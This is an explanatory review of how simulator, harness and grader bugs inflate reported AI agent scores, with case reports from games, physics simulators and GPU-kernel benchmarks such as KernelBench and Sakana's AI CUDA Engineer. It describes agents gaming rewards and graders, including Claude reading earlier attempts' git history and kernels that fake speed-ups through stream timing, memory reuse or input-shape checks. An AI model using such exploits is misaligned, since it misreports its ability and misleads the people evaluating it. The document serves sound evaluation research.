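# Simulator and Scoring Bugs That Inflate Reported AI Agent Performance

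## How a bug in a simulator or grader becomes a capability claim

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. At each step it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers trained in simulation and language models that repair software. Claims about what agents can do usually rest on a score that software produces. One program simulates the agent's environment, another picks the tasks, and another decides whether the agent succeeded. An error in any of these programs can raise the score without improving the agent's ability. A spurious capability claim is a published statement of ability that rests wholly or partly on such errors.

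### The loop and where it breaks

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the main terms with a small maze, a grid in which an agent moves towards a goal. The *environment*, or simulator, is the program that runs the maze. After each move, it returns an observation (the agent's new position) and a reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. One run from the start to the goal is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it. In this maze, each step of delay shrinks the final reward by 1%, so a shorter route earns more. An agent that has learned the maze well reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of roughly 0.84 to 0.86.

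An experiment's random choices, such as the maze layout, starting cell or initial network weights, depend on a *seed*, the number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same random sequence, and so the same choices. Patterson and colleagues stress that two agents from one learning algorithm can perform very differently, because they start with different random weights and then encounter different data. One good run is weak evidence about the algorithm, so researchers repeat the experiment with many seeds.

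The *grader* is the code that determines whether an attempt succeeded, or how well it did. The *harness* is the software around it, which sets up the tasks, runs the agent and calls the grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the grader has to check whether a reservation exists in the database.

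Now suppose someone wrote the maze carelessly. The collision check might skip one wall cell, so an agent that walks through it could reach the goal in six steps and earn about 0.94, more than any legal route allows. Or the harness might test the agent on the same ten mazes it practised on, so a memorised list of moves would score as well as real navigation skill. This is *seed leakage*, an overlap or flow of information between the seeds used for development and those used for testing. Or the grader might record a success whenever an episode ends before the step limit, so an agent that crashes the simulator on its second move would pass.

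Harnesses also have to erase traces of earlier attempts. Anthropic found that in some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on certain tasks by looking through the git history (the record of changes to a code base) from previous attempts. The connection between the environment and the learning program can also fail. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) replaced every reward with zero before it reached the learning program. The training log for two tasks then showed the best possible return, although the agents did badly.

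### What counts as a bug

An *implementation bug* is a place where the environment, harness or grader does something its designers did not intend. This definition excludes badly chosen objectives, which can produce equally misleading scores. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a badly chosen objective. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the points would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong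 way on the track.

The game in that account awarded points according to its own rules, so nothing malfunctioned. OpenAI treats the case as a misspecified reward. The error was to treat points as a measure of racing ability. The score is therefore evidence that the agent outscores people at CoastRunners, but not that it races better than they do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reports a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy regrows its shields, and the agents learned to leave those units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again.

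Benchmark answers in a model's training data are a different problem. A language model trained on the answers can give correct ones, and the grader is right to accept them, but they are not good evidence of the ability being tested. Fixing the code won't help, so the evaluator needs new questions. In *solution contamination*, the agent can find the answer during the evaluation itself, on a web page or in a leftover file. A leftover file is a fault in the set-up that the evaluator can fix by deleting it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes solution contamination from "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring system to score highly without doing the task in the intended spirit.

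These boundaries are not sharp. Dharna and colleagues sort cases by how they are repaired. A flawed objective usually needs a new reward, and a flawed environment usually needs a bug fix or an added constraint. But they call the line "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environment rules specify a task together. They could have put one episode with hide-and-seek agents under either heading, since its researchers had changed both the reward and the environment to stop the behaviour. The boat's behaviour also depended on its environment, since it would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon.

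Contamination is similarly hard to separate from environment bugs. In SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues in popular Python projects, some agents found later versions of the code in the history that came with the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) attributes such leftovers to incorrect processing of the environment. But the fixes were public, so a model may also have seen them in training. The grader records the same pass whether the model looked up the fix, remembered it or worked it out, and deleting the history prevents only the lookup.

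Sometimes the designers' intention is unclear. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy that a flight-booking test asked it to apply. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer. Whether the grader was wrong depends on what the test was meant to measure, obedience to the policy or service to the customer. NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. *Reward hacking* describes an agent's behaviour (getting high reward without doing the intended task), whereas a bug is a property of the software, and either can occur without the other.

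### The arithmetic of false passes

A *false pass* is an attempt that the grader marks as a success though the agent did not do the task. A *false fail* is the reverse. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the share of its failures that the grader passes, and *b* the share of its successes that the grader fails. Then:

observed score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The left-hand term is the real successes that the grader passes, and the right-hand term is the failures that it passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) use this equation for language models that grade other models' answers, but it holds for any pass-or-fail grader and any source of error. An agent that "reaches the goal" through a hole in the simulator's wall adds to *a*, as does one that fools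 the grading code.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the grader wrongly fails 2% of those successes. If the grader also passes 10% of the agent's failures, the score is 0.588 + 0.040, or 62.8%, which is close enough to the true rate that few people would question it. If a better optimiser then finds the same bug and exploits it on half of its failures, the score becomes 0.588 + 0.200, or 78.8%, a gain of 16 points with no change in how often the agent does the task.

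| True success rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Observed score | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2% | 62.8% | 6% |
| 60% | 50% | 2% | 78.8% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 89.2% | 1% |

Success rates on difficult benchmarks start out in the range of the 5% agent in the table. That agent can do one task in twenty but appears to do one in seven, and two thirds of its recorded successes are false. A grader that is harmless on easy tasks can therefore make scores on hard tasks badly misleading.

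In the last row the score is slightly too low. Lee and colleagues show that errors inflate the score when the true success rate is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and deflate it above that point. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 2%, the threshold is 83%. Deflation can be large when false fails are common. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score was 95% after repairs and with a less restrictive agent harness, so the grading and task faults can't account for the whole difference.

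Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true success rate:

*p* = (observed score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test with known error rates. It recovers 60% from both scores in the example, provided that each calculation uses the right value of *a*. If an evaluator measures the 10% rate on the older agent and applies it to the new one's 78.8%, the "corrected" figure is 78.2%, and almost all of the inflation remains. The false-pass rate depends on both the grader and the agent, so it can change when the agent does.

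### Why search favours bugs

A bug in a simulator or grader tends to push the reported score up, because training is a search for whatever scores well. Consider an exploit that an untrained agent hits by accident once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1,000) and a more than 99% chance within 5,000. A human tester who plays a few dozen episodes will probably never see it. Training runs are far longer. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers now commonly test agents on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience.

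An agent that finds an exploit once can learn to rely on it. In the maze, an untrained agent may wander for 200 steps before it reaches the goal, which earns a return of about 0.13. Then, in one episode, it happens to go through the faulty wall and earns 0.94. The learning rule makes the actions that led to a high return more likely, whether or not the route was legal, so the agent goes through the wall sooner and more often until it hardly does anything else. *Coding or Cheating?* makes the same point about agents that learn to program, where training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent just as it would reinforce a real solution.

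False fails have no similar mechanism to amplify them. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that a grader that accepts bad work can steer an agent towards bad work when its verdicts serve as rewards, whereas a grader that rejects good work can slow learning or lower scores but does not reward failure. The paper did not measure either effect, but the argument follows from how training works and gives a reason to expect that errors that survive a long optimisation will tend to inflate scores.

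Search can find bugs without any learning. A common way to improve a language model's results is to sample many solutions and keep one that passes the tests. *Pass@k*, a standard measure for coding, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, which in practice means that the grader accepts it. If a model cannot do a task at all but the grader accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, the model still has a 63% chance of "solving" the task in 100 independent attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that the false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts on real programs with human-written tests. The model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, and a pass on the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be false. A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

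Researchers also search for high scores. If a team tries twenty settings of an algorithm and one happens to trigger a bug that raises its score, that setting tops the results table and becomes the result the team reports.

Optimisation does not necessarily uncover every bug. An agent learns an exploit only if it tries the actions that trigger it and they earn more reward than doing the task as intended. A bug that lowers the reward will, if anything, teach the agent to avoid it. Dharna and colleagues write, from professional experience, that most experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. Their 26 cases can't show how common these loopholes are, because they collected the cases for being surprising.

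### When a shared bug cancels

Comparisons on a faulty benchmark are sometimes still fair because every method ran on the same software, but this defence applies only to rankings. The score can also be written as *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*). If two agents have the same false-pass and false-fail rates, subtracting one score from the other cancels the leading *a* and leaves the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). With rates of 10% and 2%, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 8.8. The better agent still comes out ahead, but the absolute claim ("solves 63% of tasks") is still wrong.

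It also requires equal error rates, which a bug in shared code does not guarantee. The agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 62.8%. A weaker agent that truly succeeds 55% of the time but exploits the bug on half its failures scores 76.4%, almost 14 points higher.

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's write-up of a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes one such case. In a test of AI data analysts, a newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points, and Buleandra was about to report the result to the company's researchers as real progress. The transcripts showed that the newer model often added a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is defensible in ordinary work, but in this harness it happened to avoid a defect, and much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra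 fixed it. Both models ran on identical software, and the bug turned a difference in style into points without any exploit or reward hacking.

Bugs that affect models unequally can also penalise good behaviour. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several misconfigured tasks in its own benchmark. These tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction therefore failed, while those that ignored it did better. NIST raises the more general concern that loopholes effectively penalise the models that keep closest to the intent of the instructions.

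Fiedler measured how far such differences can distort a ranking. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two language models used as graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so a researcher using the usual check for statistical noise would have picked the wrong winner. The graders were fallible models rather than buggy code, but the same algebra applies to both.

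Error rates may well differ between models in general. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on two coding benchmarks in which a model's single-attempt accuracy correlated strongly with its false-positive rate. Errors are most likely to cancel out when the agents being compared are similar and encounter a bug by accident and equally often, and least likely to when a new, stronger optimiser is compared with an old baseline. Claims of progress usually rest on that second kind of comparison.

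### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case report can prove that a bug existed and that a particular agent benefited from it, often identifying the line of code responsible. Case reports can't show how common such bugs are, because people rarely write about simulators that worked correctly. Experiments are better for measuring how much a bug changes scores. A researcher can plant a known fault, or run the same agent on the broken and repaired versions, and compare the scores. The results apply only to the faults and agents tested, and planted faults may not resemble the ones that programmers make.

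Audits examine a benchmark's tasks and graders for faults, whether or not any agent has used them, so they show that false passes are possible. Logs of real runs show that false passes happened and how often, but the count includes only those that a reviewer or detection program recognised. Neither method gives a rate for benchmarks that nobody has examined. Counts of published corrections are even harder to interpret, because a low number could mean that errors are rare or that few people recheck published results.

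## Case reports from games and physics simulators

Many of the best-known reports of agents exploiting bugs come from games and physics simulators. Strange strategies are easy to see on a screen, and the researchers who built or adapted the software can usually say which rule failed. Only some of these bugs inflated a published result.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The arena held boxes and ramps that the agents could drag or lock in place. At each step the hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of an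 episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

The earliest version of the arena had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall and run away indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The reward code worked, since the hiders did stay hidden, but no rule kept them in the arena. The team added boundary walls and a penalty, which in the published version deducts 10 points from an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square.

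Accounts differ on how often the hiders ran off with a box. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, while Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's findings, says it happened only "in rare cases". Both can be right if the strategy was unbeatable but hard to discover. Neither gives a count. Baker and colleagues saw similar behaviour in variants with one agent per team and no walls. In some of these, the hiders fled behind boxes and the agents developed no further strategies.

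The later exploits relied on the simulator's physics. In the standard arena, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected development to end there, but after 380 million episodes the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was standing on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it also moved the box. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built anything.

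Other exploits relied on the way MuJoCo handles contact between objects. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle so that it went through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle. In its blog post on the project, OpenAI writes that it is "quite often the case" that agents exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

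The reward was little help in spotting these behaviors. Baker and colleagues point out that when two teams learn against each other, the reward does not show whether both are improving or neither is. They also tracked how far the agents moved objects, but surfing showed up only as a slight rise in box movement, so someone had to look at what the agents were doing.

Baker and colleagues count surfing as the fifth of the six stages of strategy that make up their main result, but they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. The sixth stage is the defence against surfing, so disallowing the exploit leaves four stages. The paper also gives some evidence on whether the later stages brought any wider ability. When the researchers retrained agents from each stage on separate tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, handled objects about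 as well as those from later stages. On one test of memory and navigation, agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first.

### StarCraft, Doom, NetHack and Minecraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of one army. The game's built-in AI, a set of hand-written rules, controls the other army. The main score is the share of battles the learning agents win.

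Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without intermediate rewards, the rewards rose and the team thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had learned to leave the area in which the simulator let the agents control them. The built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took over and fought the battle for them. The grader correctly recorded who won, but these were false passes because the built-in AI was commanding both armies.

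The team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The hand-over turned up in the first experiments, so there is no sign that it affected the published win rates. StarCraft units normally return fire without an order, so Samvelyan and colleagues took a similar precaution and gave the agents modified units that do not. Dharna and colleagues list Foerster's account as new, seven years after the benchmark came out.

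David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) replaced the engine of the game Doom with neural networks that had learned to imitate it. One network compressed each frame into a short code, and another predicted what would come next. They then trained a small controller inside this imitation, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The controller learned to move in ways that sometimes stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it fade away.

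The fireball trick does not occur in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller could read the internal state of the predicting network, much as if a player could see the game engine's memory, and so could search for movements that made the network's predictions wrong. They warn that such a strategy scores well in the imitation but fails in the real game, usually because it reaches situations that the network's training data did not cover. No line of code needs repair, but running the controller in the original game is a simple check. Ha and Schmidhuber reported the problem themselves as a weakness of their approach, so the trick was not mistaken for skill at Doom.

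NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, provides an example of a faulty success check. Dharna and colleagues recount how Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, on a task that earlier methods often failed. When the researchers examined its games, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made the player character hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at each step. The check recorded a success whenever the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, and eventually a neighbouring monster took on that symbol. If every success happened this way, the true success rate was zero and the false-pass rate was 40%. Earlier agents had never found the loophole. The researchers suspected that their method explored more deeply and so reached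 rarer parts of the game, which fits the argument that stronger search exposes bugs that weaker search misses.

A scoring bug can also hold an agent back. In Minecraft, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough will see the item appear without having made it. The item is unusable, but the reward code in a 2022 OpenAI experiment counted it as obtained. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table it did not have, and without a table it could not make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason the agent never progressed. Another version, which had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games, made real tables.

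### Q\*bert

A bug-inflated score for Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms, reached a results table in *Back to Basics* (2018). Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter wanted to show that a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised one from OpenAI. To improve a neural network, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of it in each round, let each copy play one game and combined the changes from the best 50.

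One of the resulting agents completed the first level of Q\*bert and then jumped between platforms in what looked like a random order. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms started to blink and the score climbed to almost a million points before time ran out. The researchers noticed this when they inspected the agents' games, and they write that they do not know why the game behaves this way. They then tested the same network in 30 games with slightly different openings, and 22 ended with a low score.

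They trained each method three times and reported the average over 30 test games for each run:

| Method, after five hours of training | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

The best run's standard deviation of 433,050 is far larger than its mean of 263,242, which suggests that the average mixes two very different kinds of game. Eight games at roughly 970,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would produce both figures. A typical game would not have scored anywhere near the mean, and the median would have been low.

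Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the bug in the text and present it among the paper's contributions as a route to "unprecedented high scores". It had little effect on their main comparison because they used a statistical test based on ranks, in which a win by a million points counts no more than a win by ten. Across all eight games, the simple method was significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7, so the conclusion that the two methods are about equally good does not depend on Q\*bert. But anyone who copies the averages without the explanation will credit the simple method with 20 times its rival's score.

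### Faults in the Atari emulator

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a package built around an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report several faults in the package that they found by chance. Most studies stop a game after 5 or 30 minutes, and they wanted to remove this limit. Without it, BattleZone regularly got stuck and Yar's Revenge occasionally did. Once a game was stuck, more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. A single stuck episode can spoil a whole training run. The usual time limit had hidden this fault, and the researchers replaced the limit with a rule that ends any game after five minutes without a reward.

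Another fault resets the score in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. When the score reaches a million, the emulator issues a reward of minus one million, and the count starts again from zero. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points is therefore recorded as scoring 50,000, far less than a weaker agent that earns 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues first saw this in their own experiments, where the Asterix score rose to a million and then collapsed to apparently random values, although the agent was still playing almost perfectly. The agent's play may not have suffered because Atari training commonly shrinks every reward to between −1 and 1, so the loss of a million points would have counted as a loss of one.

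Toromanoff and colleagues recognised the pattern of this fault in the published Asterix scores of Rainbow and Ape-X, two leading Atari agents of the time. The fault lowered the scores and made the ranking of strong agents on that game close to meaningless. Toromanoff and colleagues found no legitimate reward below −1,000 in the 61 games they tested, so they suggest checking other games for rewards far below that, which probably come from a counter rolling over.

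The published scores that were too high had another cause, a mistake about the time limit. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. The highest score on Atlantis, 2,311,815, came from the paper that introduced PPO, a popular training algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues call it "almost certainly wrong", because no agent could earn that much in 30 minutes. The developers of an earlier agent, C51, had made the same mistake and later added an erratum. These were errors in how researchers set up the evaluation, and the emulator was working normally. (The emulator is also fully deterministic, which lets an agent score well by memorising its moves, but that is a weakness of the test design and needs separate treatment.)

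### Whether exploiting a bug is a skill

Chrabaszcz and colleagues count the Q\*bert bug in their algorithm's favour, and the way some people play games gives this view some support. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, search for glitches and practise them for months, and few people would call the result unskilled. On this view, the game is whatever the program does. The designers' intentions are not in the code and nobody gave them to the agent, so an agent that finds a million points has played better than one that does not.

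Dharna and colleagues agree with the designers. The hide-and-seek team wanted strategies that a person might try in a real game, where a flaw in the physics engine is of no use. An exploit stops working once someone fixes the bug, so it is poor evidence of what the agent could do elsewhere.

Speedrunning does not really settle the matter for the first camp, because speedrunners commonly rank runs with and without glitches separately. They accept both as achievements but do not compare them. The same approach works for agents. An evolved network did score nearly a million points on this version of Q\*bert, but to claim that it plays better than a rival or a person, both must follow the same rules about glitches. Toromanoff and colleagues propose comparing Atari agents with human world records, which would mean little if only one side used a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were mostly claiming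 that their search method can find unusual solutions. The bug is fair evidence for that claim, but weak evidence, since only one training run in three found it.

Whether an exploit counts as a skill also depends on how well the agent controls it. A speedrunner can usually set up a glitch on purpose, but the Q\*bert network succeeded in 8 games out of 30 and did badly in the rest, which looks more like a lucky routine than a technique. Box surfing has a better claim to be a skill, because the seekers had to fetch a box, bring it to a ramp, climb onto it and steer, in arenas with random layouts. The argument that exploits can be skills does not apply to the StarCraft agents, which only left the battlefield, or to the Doom controller, whose trick does not work in the actual game.

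### The two collections

Many of these stories survive because researchers collected them. Joel Lehman and colleagues assembled the first large collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which a journal published in 2020. They gathered and fact-checked accounts from people who work on evolutionary computation and artificial life, where programs or simulated creatures evolve by variation and selection. In one story, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed and got tall, rigid towers that moved quickly by falling over. Such stories had mostly spread by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues explain that these events rarely fit into a standard scientific paper, because researchers fix the bug, refocus the experiment and report only the final result.

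*AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues released in August 2026, extends the idea to the rest of AI. They asked for anecdotes through their professional networks and social media, and wrote directly to researchers they thought had a story. They wanted cases in which an AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and they included a sample anecdote to show the length, detail and "surprise factor" they were looking for. Of the paper's 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from published interviews, blog posts and papers. Contributors were to have a chance to read the paper before final publication.

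Of the 26 accounts, six concern weaknesses in the environment, six flawed rewards, six large pretrained models, four superhuman or optimal play, and four AI in scientific research. Even the environment group is not limited to simulator bugs, since it includes a circuit that evolved into a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers.

Most accounts in the collections come from the people who ran the experiments, so they are strong evidence that a mechanism exists. Some exploits have turned up more than once. A six-legged simulated robot in the first collection learned to move upside down without using its feet, and a humanoid in the second learned to slide along on its hips. Different algorithms trained the two robots, so it is hard to attribute such behaviour to one unusual method.

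Like other case reports, these accounts don't show how often such bugs occur. They also include a bug only if an agent found it, a researcher noticed, and the result was striking enough to retell. In the hide-and-seek, StarCraft, NetHack and Q\*bert cases, the researchers noticed because they looked at the agents' behaviour and saw that it was bizarre. If a simulator had slightly too little friction, its robots would walk a little too fast but look normal, so nobody would report the bug.

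The filters would also leave both collections with few false claims from the literature, even if such claims were common. The stories come from researchers who caught a bug in time to correct their results, since those who missed one had no story to tell. Toromanoff and colleagues found the Atari errors differently, by rerunning the benchmark under their own rules and comparing their scores with the published ones.

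## Case reports from automated GPU programming

People rerunning published results also uncovered some well-documented false claims about language models that write GPU code. The usual sign of these exploits was a program that seemed to run impossibly fast, since there was no bizarre on-screen behaviour to notice.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and a *kernel* is a program that runs on it. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels for operations such as multiplying matrices. Most researchers never write kernels themselves and instead use PyTorch, a Python library that calls kernels that specialists have already tuned. Faster kernels save hardware and electricity, but writing them takes rare expertise, so several teams have tried to have language models write them. These teams mostly use CUDA, Nvidia's platform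 for programming its GPUs.

### How KernelBench grades a kernel

The usual test is *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 tasks. Each task is a short PyTorch program, and the model must write a replacement that gives the same output in less time. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

The harness first runs the reference program and the new kernel on five random inputs and compares the outputs. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that the default settings, which its developers tightened, were a tolerance of 0.01, one warm-up run and ten timed runs. The *speed-up* is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time, so a value below 1x is a slowdown. The benchmark's own score is the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and exceeds a chosen speed-up. Teams often publish the average speed-up instead, which a few very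 large values can dominate.

### Faults in the output check and the timer

The simplest exploit was to submit an empty kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, explains that the harness read the kernel's output from the same region of memory as the reference output. If the reference had already run, an empty kernel left its output in place, so the harness compared the reference with itself and recorded a perfect match.

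The timing fault involved *streams*, which are queues of GPU work that can run concurrently. The harness placed a start marker in the main stream, ran the kernel and placed an end marker in the same stream. A kernel could open a second stream and send the real computation there, which left the main stream with almost nothing to do, so the end marker recorded its time almost immediately. The harness did not wait for the whole GPU to finish until after it had placed the end marker.

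Suppose PyTorch needs 9 ms for a task and the new kernel needs 10 ms, but the main stream reaches its end marker after 0.5 ms. The harness reports a speed-up of 9 / 0.5, or 18x. The true figure is 9 / 10, or 0.9x, so the kernel is slower than the code it replaces. The kernel's output may be correct, in which case testing it on more inputs would not reveal the problem.

Other exploits relied on test inputs that were too few or too alike. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Every test input lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the input itself. The model's kernel checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, which gave a 374x speed-up. Negative numbers in an array of the original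 size exposed the exploit, but inputs of other sizes would not have, because the kernel ran a proper ReLU on them.

A kernel that returns only zeros can pass in a similar way if every correct output lies within 0.01 of zero, because zero is then inside the tolerance. Testing more inputs can't help when a task's correct output is constant. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks (23, 80 and 83) whose output is zero whatever the input. Task 83 on Level 2, for example, ends by replacing every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. A kernel that skips the computation and returns zeros is correct on these tasks, and its speed-up is real, but it isn't evidence of skill at GPU programming.

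The reference program can also be wasteful. Task 12 on Level 1 multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and does about 69 billion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. Multiplying each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry takes about 17 million. A kernel that does this is correct and much faster than the reference, but so is a single line of ordinary PyTorch.

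### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. Language models translate a PyTorch program into a CUDA kernel and then propose variants. The harness tests the variants, and the system shows the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, before they propose the next batch. The system sampled 40 kernels per task.

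Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations. But the paper's median speed-up was 1.34x over all 250 tasks and 1.52x over the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch. The two largest speed-ups among the highlighted Level 2 results were 128x on task 23, where the answer is always zero, and 85x on task 13, where it is another constant.

Sakana's team knew before the release that the system could cheat. The technology site *Hackster* reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that Sakana had thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. After the release, a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and found bogus ones, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). In one widely shared rerun, a kernel with a listed speed-up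 of 150x ran three times slower than PyTorch, so the published figure overstated the kernel's speed by a factor of about 450.

By 24 February Sakana had acknowledged, in a statement quoted by *Hackster*, that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the harness more robust and promised a revised paper. According to a summary on the news site Techmeme, its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary corrected gains were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which is a speed-up of 1.1x to 2x.

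Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran an updated system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2. The average speed-up was 3.13x on all the tasks and 1.49x without those they considered contaminated.

| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | 10–100x on common operations | Up to 2.5x on a new benchmark |
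| KernelBench tasks | 250 | 200 |
| Overall speed-up | Median 1.34x | Mean 3.13x, or 1.49x without contaminated tasks |
| Diagonal matrix task | 57x, as a highlight | 51x, as an example of a faulty task |

The columns are not directly comparable because the revised system used newer language models, and the first overall figure is a median while the later ones are means. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x is a fairer comparison because it concerns one set of results, but it does not isolate the effect of cheating. The filters removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, about 60 of them only because a language model judged the reference program inefficient, so they probably removed some genuine gains along with the false ones.

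One example in the revised paper is a kernel for task 13 with a reported speed-up of 124x. Its code contains all the loops for the required convolution (the main computation in image-processing networks) but never uses their result. According to a comment in the code, the next operation always gives 1.0, so the kernel writes the constant that follows from this. The code would look like a serious implementation to a reader who skimmed it.

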